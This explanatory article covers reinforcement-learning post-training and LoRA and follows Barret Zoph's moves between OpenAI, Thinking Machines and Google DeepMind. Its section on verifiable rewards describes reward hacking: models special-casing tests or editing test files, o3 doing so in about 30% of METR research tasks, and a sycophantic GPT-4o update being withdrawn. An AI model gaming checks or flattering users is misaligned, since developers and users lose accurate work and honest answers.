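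Collecting more human preferences doesn't necessarily fix this. According to extracts from a press article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on choices that ChatGPT users made between pairs of answers, millions of times a day. Engineers kept using these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update for being too flattering. GPT-4o first came out while Zoph was running post-training, but the withdrawn update came out seven months after he left.

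### Rewards that a computer can check

Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the results directly, by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.

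A bare 1 or 0 doesn't show whether the model did well or badly for a problem of that difficulty. Group-normalised methods deal with this by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers with one another. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the calculation, each answer gets an advantage:

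$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes that answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The group mean serves the same purpose as the baseline in Zoph's architecture search.

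| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Rare successes and rare failures each produce a large update to the model. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The Chinese company Xiaomi therefore discards such groups when training its two *MiMo-V2.6* models (2026). A grader, itself an AI agent, also compares the answers in a group, because two programs can pass the same tests and still differ a lot in quality.

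An automatic check avoids the reward model's mistakes but still allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests can write special cases for those tests or edit the test file. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

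Over-optimisation and sycophancy are both reward hacking in this broad sense, because the model being trained exploits a reward model. The remedy for both is a better score, and post-training teams now put much of their work into making one. A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement describes a team that builds data, graders, training methods and environments (simulated workplaces in which a model can act) for agents.

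### How much computing it takes

Post-training used to take little computing compared with pre-training, and in some projects it still does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing for its pre-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning in its released model, against about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. That count leaves out tests and discarded runs.

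Larger developers have been spending much more. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it said it had increased the computing used for reinforcement learning by another factor of ten and was still seeing gains. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models and $0.9 million for the smaller. During that training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

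In the Xiaomi figures, writing answers took 43.8% of the larger model's budget, grading them took 12.7%, and adjusting the model took 43.5%. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, or about 25,000 answers in all. The answers averaged more than 100,000 tokens because the model was carrying out long tasks. A post-training leader now has to manage generating and grading answers on a huge scale, as well as the training itself.

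*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments comparing methods, followed by a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The results of that run closely matched those predicted by a curve fitted to its early part. The paper also reports that some methods that look better in small experiments turn out worse in large ones, so a laboratory can't just pick the method that does best in a small trial.

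*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks at how to divide a fixed training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. It estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises as the total budget grows. But better pre-training raised the reward from a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pre-training data made the reward climb faster. The estimate for large budgets is an extrapolation, and I don't expect it to hold exactly for the biggest models.

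### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, with all this computing, teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training raises pass@1 but the base model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, then training has mostly improved reliability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern. The base model could already produce the trained models' solutions, and training often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

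Group normalisation gives a reason to expect this. If the model never solves a problem, every answer in the group scores 0 and there is no signal to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument, but treats the missing signal as a limit of the standard method that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that a model can improve at sub-tasks it sometimes gets right and combine them into solutions it never had. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time, so the solution is new for practical purposes even though the base model could already do each step.

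So the two sides partly disagree about what to call an ability, and I doubt pass@k alone could settle that. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead looked at which words make the difference. They tested a small model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from a hard school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.00% to 19.32%.

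They then had the base model write the answers while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. They did this at only about 4% of positions, yet success rose to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to produce 35% of the gain. Inserting the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement helped much less, so the content of the inserted tokens mattered.

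This fits the view that the base model already had most of the competence. It doesn't quite prove it, because each borrowed token changes everything that follows, and answers grew to nearly twice their original length. The base model also would usually not have made the choices that made the difference. The mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so training had reduced the model's variety somewhat. The result comes from one small model in one subject, though, and may not carry over to agents that train for weeks on long software tasks.

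### What Zoph did at OpenAI

Zoph's part in this work is easiest to establish for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Dawson (2023), in *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, an article from his old university, says he joined OpenAI in September 2022 as tech lead and played "a fundamental role" in developing the model. The title supports the account in which he worked his way up to vice president. (Zoph's own home page gives the higher title above an update date of February 2023, but people often forget to change such dates.)

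OpenAI's acknowledgements for ChatGPT name Schulman first and Zoph second. The eleven names after Schulman's run alphabetically by first name, from Barret to Shengjia, before the order changes. Schulman seems to be listed first as leader, followed by a core group of eleven, so Zoph's second place probably reflects alphabetical order and not seniority.

In its credits for reinforcement learning and alignment, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Schulman as overall lead and Zoph as "Overall training lead". Shengjia Zhao led work on the reward model, Luke Metz led the infrastructure, and Liam Fedus, Zoph's co-author at Google, led the "data flywheel", presumably the cycle of collecting data from use and training on it. Zoph therefore had a senior technical role in training GPT-4 with these methods, but he did not invent them and was not in overall charge.

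Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and his biography at HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, says that he led the creation of ChatGPT and co-led the post-training team from 2022 to 2024. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also introduces him as ChatGPT's leader. Maginative's *Two More Executives Depart OpenAI* (2024) reproduced part of Zoph's leaving note, in which he wrote that he had arrived shortly before ChatGPT came out and that he and Schulman had built the post-training team from nothing. This is consistent with Schulman's biography. Zoph's claim is about the team and not the technique, which OpenAI had published before the team was built.

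By 2024 Zoph's documented role was largely managerial. His team had the broad responsibilities listed on his website, and public sources rarely credit him personally with specific results. The clearest example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and released in September 2024. OpenAI's credits list Zoph under executive leadership, with the note "organization", and not among the researchers. They list Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Fedus and others as leaders of the reasoning research. Zoph presumably helped run the organisation that produced o1, but the credits don't support calling him one of its inventors.

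Zoph's best-documented technical work in post-training, from 2022 and 2023, concerns learning from human preferences. His record at OpenAI on the newer reasoning methods is that of a manager, which may be what Google wanted from a vice president.

Zoph and Schulman later gave a talk about the period. Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) listed it for 28 January 2025. According to the abstract, the talk would cover ChatGPT's history from early prototypes to a large product, the difficulties of training a model for conversation and running it at scale, and open problems such as factual accuracy and a better grasp of context. The event page still listed Zoph as a vice president at OpenAI, four months after he announced he was leaving.

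### The departures of 25 September 2024

Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024) also lists the May departures of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was on leave until the end of the year.

On Wednesday 25 September, Murati announced that she was leaving after six and a half years, to make "time and space to do my own exploration". Within hours McGrew and Zoph said they were leaving too, which Zoph called a very difficult decision. OpenAI had just released o1 and, according to Maginative, was reportedly raising billions of dollars at a valuation of about $150 billion.

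In a note to staff that Fortune quoted, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", although three such senior people leaving on one day looked like a joint walkout. He said the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce everything at once, so that the company could hand over to new leaders smoothly. He added that he wouldn't pretend it was natural for the change to be so abrupt. Altman had an interest in presenting the exits as orderly, but none of the three publicly contradicted him at the time.

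Mark Chen became senior vice president of research, leading the research organisation with Pachocki, the chief scientist. McKay reported in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* that Fedus would take over post-training. Metz, who had led the infrastructure for GPT-4's reinforcement learning, left soon after Zoph.

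## Thinking Machines Lab, the dismissal and the second period at OpenAI

Murati, Zoph and Metz left OpenAI in the autumn of 2024 and were soon working together again at Thinking Machines Lab. The company launched publicly in February 2025 with Murati as chief executive and Zoph as chief technology officer. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, also lists Schulman among the founders. Fortune (2025) reported that he left Anthropic after a very short stay specifically to work with Murati. The other two of the six co-founders were Lilian Weng, who had also worked at OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch.

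The company said on its website that its goal was "to make AI systems more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". In April 2025, amid reports of a very large first investment, Fortune remarked that it wasn't yet clear what the company did.

### Two billion dollars before a product

The $2 billion investment of July 2025 was a seed round, the company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called it the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. The backers included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Accel and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

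Most reports put the company's valuation at $12 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2025) put it at $10 billion and dated the round to June. Both figures probably describe the same deal, with $10 billion being the valuation before the $2 billion investment and $12 billion the valuation after it. If so, the investors received about a sixth of the shares.

Reports disagree about whether the later talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion were still going on when Zoph left. 机器之心 described them as over, while The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* described the company as still seeking the money.

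Investors were paying largely for the people. In *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile published six days before the dismissal, Rumage (2026) put "elite talent" first among the company's assets, ahead of its funding and technology. Tulloch, one of the founders, had already left for Meta in the autumn.

### Tinker and low-rank adaptation

When Zoph left, Thinking Machines had published research papers and blog posts and released one product, Tinker, an online service for fine-tuning other developers' models. The company launched it for a limited group of users in October 2025 and opened it to everyone in December.

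Tinker works with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, and the training runs on Thinking Machines' cluster of processors. In its announcement, Thinking Machines Lab said it would handle scheduling, allocating processors and recovering from failures. Customers can switch models by changing one piece of text in the program. The largest models on offer included Qwen-235B-A22B, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for each token.

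Customers could already fine-tune models on many processors with free software such as DeepSpeed. But as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Fine-Tuning Simplified* pointed out, people without their own processors have to request them from a cloud company and manage complicated configuration files. DeepLearning.AI expected Tinker to be most useful to academic researchers, start-ups and mid-sized companies. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* uses Tinker to teach fine-tuning.

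The service has a few basic commands, which customers combine into whatever training method they want. The `sample` command has the model write an answer. The `forward_backward` command runs the model on some text and calculates how each adjustable number should change, and another command makes the change. For supervised fine-tuning, the customer's program runs the last two commands repeatedly on example answers. For reinforcement learning, it first samples a group of answers, scores them with the customer's own grader and converts the scores into advantages, as described earlier for verifiable rewards. It then sends the answers back with their advantages, which makes the model more likely to write the good ones.

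Tinker doesn't adjust the whole model. A neural network keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix alone and trains a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $W'$ is the one the customised model uses. $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices whose product is the correction. Take a matrix with three rows and three columns, and let $B$ be a single column and $A$ a single row:

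$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&-0.2\\0.2&0&-0.4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here six numbers determine nine changes. Every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row, so the nine changes can't vary independently. The number of columns in $B$ (and rows in $A$) is called the rank. It is 1 here, and a higher rank loosens the restriction.

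The saving is small for a matrix this size but grows quickly as the matrix gets larger. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. $B$ normally starts at zero, so at first the customised model behaves exactly like the original.

LoRA also lets customers share hardware, which is why Thinking Machines chose it. Every customer using the same base model needs the same $W$, and only $B$ and $A$ differ. At two bytes per parameter, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model takes 470 gigabytes. Ten customers who fine-tuned it in the ordinary way would need ten copies, or 4,700 gigabytes. If each customer's correction were 1% of the model's size, one shared copy and ten corrections would take 517 gigabytes. These figures leave out the working memory that training needs, which is also much larger for ordinary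 fine-tuning. Each token must still pass through the whole model, so LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces calculation.

Days before Tinker came out, Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*. According to Kellogg's (2025) summary in *ThinkyMachines*, its main finding was that LoRA matches ordinary fine-tuning when the training data is fairly small, though not for pre-training. LoRA works especially well for reinforcement learning, because the rewards contain so little information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so a million graded attempts supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The correction to the single matrix above already takes up about twice that. An example answer gives the model more information, because it can learn from every token. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

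Tinker, a tool for post-training, is close to Zoph's field, but it isn't clear how much of it was his work. He told the Wall Street Journal that he spent two months as an individual contributor (someone who does technical work without managing people) and took part in several projects, which he didn't name (reported in The Independent, 2026).

### 12 to 14 January 2026

The public record of the break covers three days, and almost all of it concerns the first and the last.

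On Monday 12 January, Zoph met Murati and other employees. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, he and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions, and Murati asked in reply why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, later told her staff that on the same day Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving. The two accounts may describe the same conversation.

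**Tuesday 13 January.** No published account describes anything that happened between Zoph and the company on this day.

On Wednesday 14 January, Murati told a company-wide meeting that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher from the founding team, each posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting, according to a source quoted by Woo and Palazzolo (2026) in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*.

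The technology reporter Kylie Robison broke the news in a post on X, reproduced in *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati* (Gairola, 2026). She cited two sources who said the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". That evening Murati wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with him. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* (Outlook Business) reported that she had replaced him as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, formerly of Meta and a co-creator of PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks.

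An hour after Murati's post, Simo announced on X that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. She said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks.

### What each side said

Murati, Simo and Zoph have each given an account. Some of what they said is on the public record, and the rest comes from leaks.

| Who gave the account | What it was | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Murati, in public | The company had "parted ways" with Zoph | Her post on X |
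| Murati, to staff | She fired him for "unethical conduct" | Unnamed sources, in Robison's post and Palazzolo's newsletter item *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up* |
| Murati, to staff | She fired him for poor performance and speaking with competitors | One unnamed source, in Woo and Palazzolo |
| Murati, to staff | There were problems with his performance and his conduct | An internal statement, in the Wall Street Journal |
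| Simo, to OpenAI staff | He said on Monday that he was considering leaving, and Murati fired him on Wednesday; OpenAI did not share the concerns about him | A memo, in Bloomberg and WIRED |
| Zoph | The company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" | His statement to the Wall Street Journal |

Zoph added that the company had never told him he was being dismissed for poor performance or unethical conduct, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

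The leaked versions of what Murati told staff differ in wording, but they could all be parts of one announcement. They come from different outlets, which makes it likely that she criticised Zoph's performance and conduct in front of the company. They are much weaker evidence that the criticism was justified, because someone at the meeting could accurately report what she said without knowing anything else about the matter.

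Simo's memo has a similar weakness. Bloomberg and WIRED both reported its contents, so there is little doubt about what she wrote. But nobody has reported that anyone from OpenAI attended Monday's meeting, so Simo probably learned about it from Zoph or the colleagues leaving with him, and her account adds little independent support to his. She was also defending a hire she had just made when she wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns, and she didn't say whether OpenAI had looked into them.

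Zoph's and Murati's accounts differ most sharply over why she dismissed him when she did. Zoph's account implies that his plan to leave prompted the dismissal, while Murati's reported statements imply that his work and behaviour did. The timing doesn't settle the question, because an employer could decide to dismiss an executive for poor performance and then act sooner on learning that he was negotiating with a competitor. Nobody has established whether Murati had decided to fire him before Monday.

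Zoph's quoted denial doesn't necessarily contradict the report that Murati challenged him about his work on the Monday. He denied that the company had given poor performance as the reason for firing him, but he could have heard complaints about his work without being told they were the reason. The Independent paraphrased him more broadly, as denying that the company had ever raised performance problems with him, which would contradict the report.

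The Journal's sources said that Zoph took a break from work in 2025 and returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Zoph replied that managers often go back to individual work, and that he had taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. He evidently kept the title of chief technology officer, since every outlet used it when he left. The Journal's sources also said that Murati learned in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him.

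Unnamed sources cited by WIRED and other outlets made a more serious allegation, that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors. Nobody has verified this, but some articles, including eWEEK's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* (2026), stated it as fact. The phrase "speaking with competitors" may have contributed to the confusion. OpenAI has confirmed that it talked to Zoph for weeks about a job, so he was speaking with a competitor. This is normal when changing employers in the same field, and it doesn't show whether he disclosed secrets.

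Thinking Machines has not said publicly what the "unethical conduct" was. When Kahn and Goldman asked Zoph and both companies about it that week, none of them commented on the record.

### The other departures

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reportedly leaving the next day, with Guy also going to OpenAI. The company therefore lost five people within days, four of them to OpenAI. Tulloch had already gone to Meta, so half of the six founders had left within a year of the launch.

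Their reasons may have had little to do with the dispute over Zoph. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money. The researcher also said that the lack of a clear product direction had frustrated staff, but that the company had recently dealt with this. Kahn and Goldman added that smaller laboratories can struggle to get enough processors for research.

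The former researcher also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its best-known staff. This is one unnamed person's speculation, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to want three experienced researchers anyway. Whatever Simo intended, the hires did damage the fundraising, and several of the company's investors told Palazzolo that the news had caught them completely off guard.

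In January, Kahn and Goldman listed the lack of a widely available model among Thinking Machines' weaknesses. Six months later, on 15 July 2026, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report about the company's first AI model for broad use. The company calls its models Inkling. They changed its business considerably, because Tinker had previously been a way to adapt other companies' models. Chintala was running the technical side by then, and nothing public shows how much of Zoph's earlier work went into the Inkling models.

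Weng announced later in July that she was leaving too. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Within days, The Information reported that she was also returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave in a year, and only Murati and Schulman remained.

### From research to enterprise

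OpenAI rehired Zoph into its product organisation. He reported to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to him. None of them reported to Mark Chen, who led research. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean the three wanted to do more applied work than they could at Thinking Machines.

A week later Simo's reorganisation memo gave Zoph the enterprise job. He had never had a comparable one.

The Verge later called him head of enterprise AI sales, which suggests that he managed salespeople. The memo suggests a broader role. According to Goldman, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would stop leading product and engineering for business customers but keep running OpenAI's commercial functions. If Lightcap kept the commercial side, Zoph probably took over mainly the work of building and adapting products for companies, which would suit a researcher with his background better than running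 a sales force. However, WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) described his reported responsibilities as involving contracts, pricing, support for customers installing the software, and complaints that needed a senior decision, so the job may well have included both product and sales work.

Public sources credit him with very little in those five months. OpenAI launched Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside companies, while he was general manager, but it isn't clear how much of Frontier existed before he arrived.

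In early April, less than three months after Zoph's return, Simo, who had hired him, went on medical leave, according to a memo seen by Axios for *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). On the same day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Lightcap was moving to special projects, including a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer and a former chief executive of the workplace software company Slack, filled in for both Simo and Lightcap. Lightcap and Dresser were now both selling to the customers Zoph was responsible for, and nobody has reported who managed Zoph after Simo went on leave.

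A second reorganisation followed about a month later. TokenFeed, a news site summarising a report in The Verge, wrote that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had formally taken charge of product strategy and divided the work into four areas. Nick Turley, who had led ChatGPT, took over the enterprise area, which appeared to be Zoph's job. Zoph may have kept the sales side, which would explain why The Verge still described him as head of enterprise sales in June, but no public account describes how he and Turley divided the work.

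### The departure in June

OpenAI confirmed on 19 June that Zoph had left. Neither he nor the company gave a reason. WinBuzzer noted that it was unclear who would take over his sales responsibilities, and cautioned against treating the Thinking Machines allegations as the reason he left.

OpenAI knew about the allegations when it rehired Zoph, and no report has connected them to his exit. The reorganisation is a more likely cause, because it came only weeks before he left and seems to have given another executive much of his area. He may also have wanted to return to research, as he did two months later at DeepMind. Both explanations rest only on timing, and both could be true.

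Zoph was the first of four people with some responsibility for OpenAI's business customers that year to leave or announce their departure. Simo left in July and Lightcap in August. By the middle of August, Dresser had announced that she was leaving too, and Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that Dali Rajic, from Google's cybersecurity company Wiz, would replace her. OpenAI's revenue from business customers was growing at the time, with the annualised figure up 32% in July alone.

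## The change of leadership at Google DeepMind in summer 2026

In the ten weeks between Zoph's exit from OpenAI and his post about joining Google DeepMind, DeepMind fell further behind schedule with its main new model, its chief executive stepped down, and several of its best-known researchers left or said they were leaving.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the weakness in coding

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, at its I/O conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Google missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but gave dates for only two. At the start of August the model was still unreleased, although Google had released three smaller Flash models and said it had begun training Gemini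 4.

In the Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) put the delay at two months. Two people told him that Google had held the model back because internal tests showed it still trailed competitors in areas such as coding.

Three DeepMind engineers similarly told Nolan that a failure to prioritize coding enough had caused the delays. One said the mistake dated from summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its competitors worked on coding and agents. Two of Cai's sources added that computing capacity was short and that Gemini's many project leaders disagreed, which left fewer resources for coding. Google declined to comment to Reuters on those claims.

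Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. On his firm's index of overall performance, Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. The index comparison is a little unfair to Google because Flash is its smaller, cheaper line, but Google had released nothing stronger. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) put the gap in coding at roughly six months.

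Google's spokesperson told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing and that the team was already working on the next generation. The spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work (carrying out long tasks with tools), and said its teams were focused on it. The cause of this weakness is still unclear. The engineers' explanation is plausible, but it comes from a few unnamed people who may not have seen how Google divided its computing capacity.

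The pressure on DeepMind came more from the size of Google's investment in AI than from a shortage of money. Albergotti reported that quarterly revenue had risen 24% to $120 billion, though spending on data centres and other equipment had made free cash flow negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, put Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products.

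### The departures in June

In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Singh (2026) reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* that Jumper announced his move on 19 June, after nearly nine years at DeepMind. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis in 2024 for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

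By 25 June, two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were also preparing to join Anthropic, according to the Bloomberg reporting summarised by McCann (2026) in *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push*. The next month, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Some members had left and others had moved to different work. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* explained that the system had largely done the job it was built for and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

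The departures probably hurt Gemini more than biology. Earlier in the year, according to The Decoder, Jumper and Adler had moved to "Code Strike", an internal team Google assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Pritzel had been working on pre-training. Google's coding effort lost two senior people while the company was holding back a model partly because of its coding.

Employees told Nolan that people left because of aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

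Some staff also objected to a deal Google had signed in April that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. A group in London began a campaign for union recognition in May, and Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June. Nolan did not link the exits of Shazeer or Jumper to this dispute.

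### The announcement of 5 August

On Wednesday 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis published their letter. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. His responsibilities cover Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

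| Responsibility | Before 5 August 2026 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Running Google DeepMind | Hassabis, as chief executive | Kavukcuoglu, as senior vice president |
| Developing the Gemini models | Kavukcuoglu, in practice, for more than a year | Kavukcuoglu |
| Technical co-leads of Gemini | Dean and Vinyals, and Shazeer until June | All three gone or leaving |
| Gemini app team | Part of Hassabis's organisation | Part of Kavukcuoglu's organisation |
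| Chief scientist | Dean, for Google's AI work | Hassabis, for the whole of Alphabet |
| Google's chief AI architect | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |
| Isomorphic Labs (drug discovery) | Hassabis | Hassabis |

The change was less abrupt than it looked. According to Reuters (2025), Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu a senior vice president in June 2025, when he created the job of chief AI architect for him. In that job Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai, and as chief technology officer he reported to Hassabis. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said Hassabis had handed over the management of Gemini soon after starting it in 2023. At an event in June, Google co-founder Sergey Brin described his own part as poking and prodding the team. He added that "Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff", as The Straits Times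 reported.

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. They said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred to work as a scientist. People close to Hassabis would naturally describe the move this way, but other people's accounts of Kavukcuoglu's growing role fit their description well.

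Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) felt close, and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A spokesperson told Reuters that he will advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders but have few direct reports. Alphabet gave Cai no details about what prompted the moves. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute them to the model delays. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan thought the model trouble might have sped up a shift that was already under way. This seems the most likely account, since a long handover explains who took over but not why the change became official in a month when the flagship model was late.

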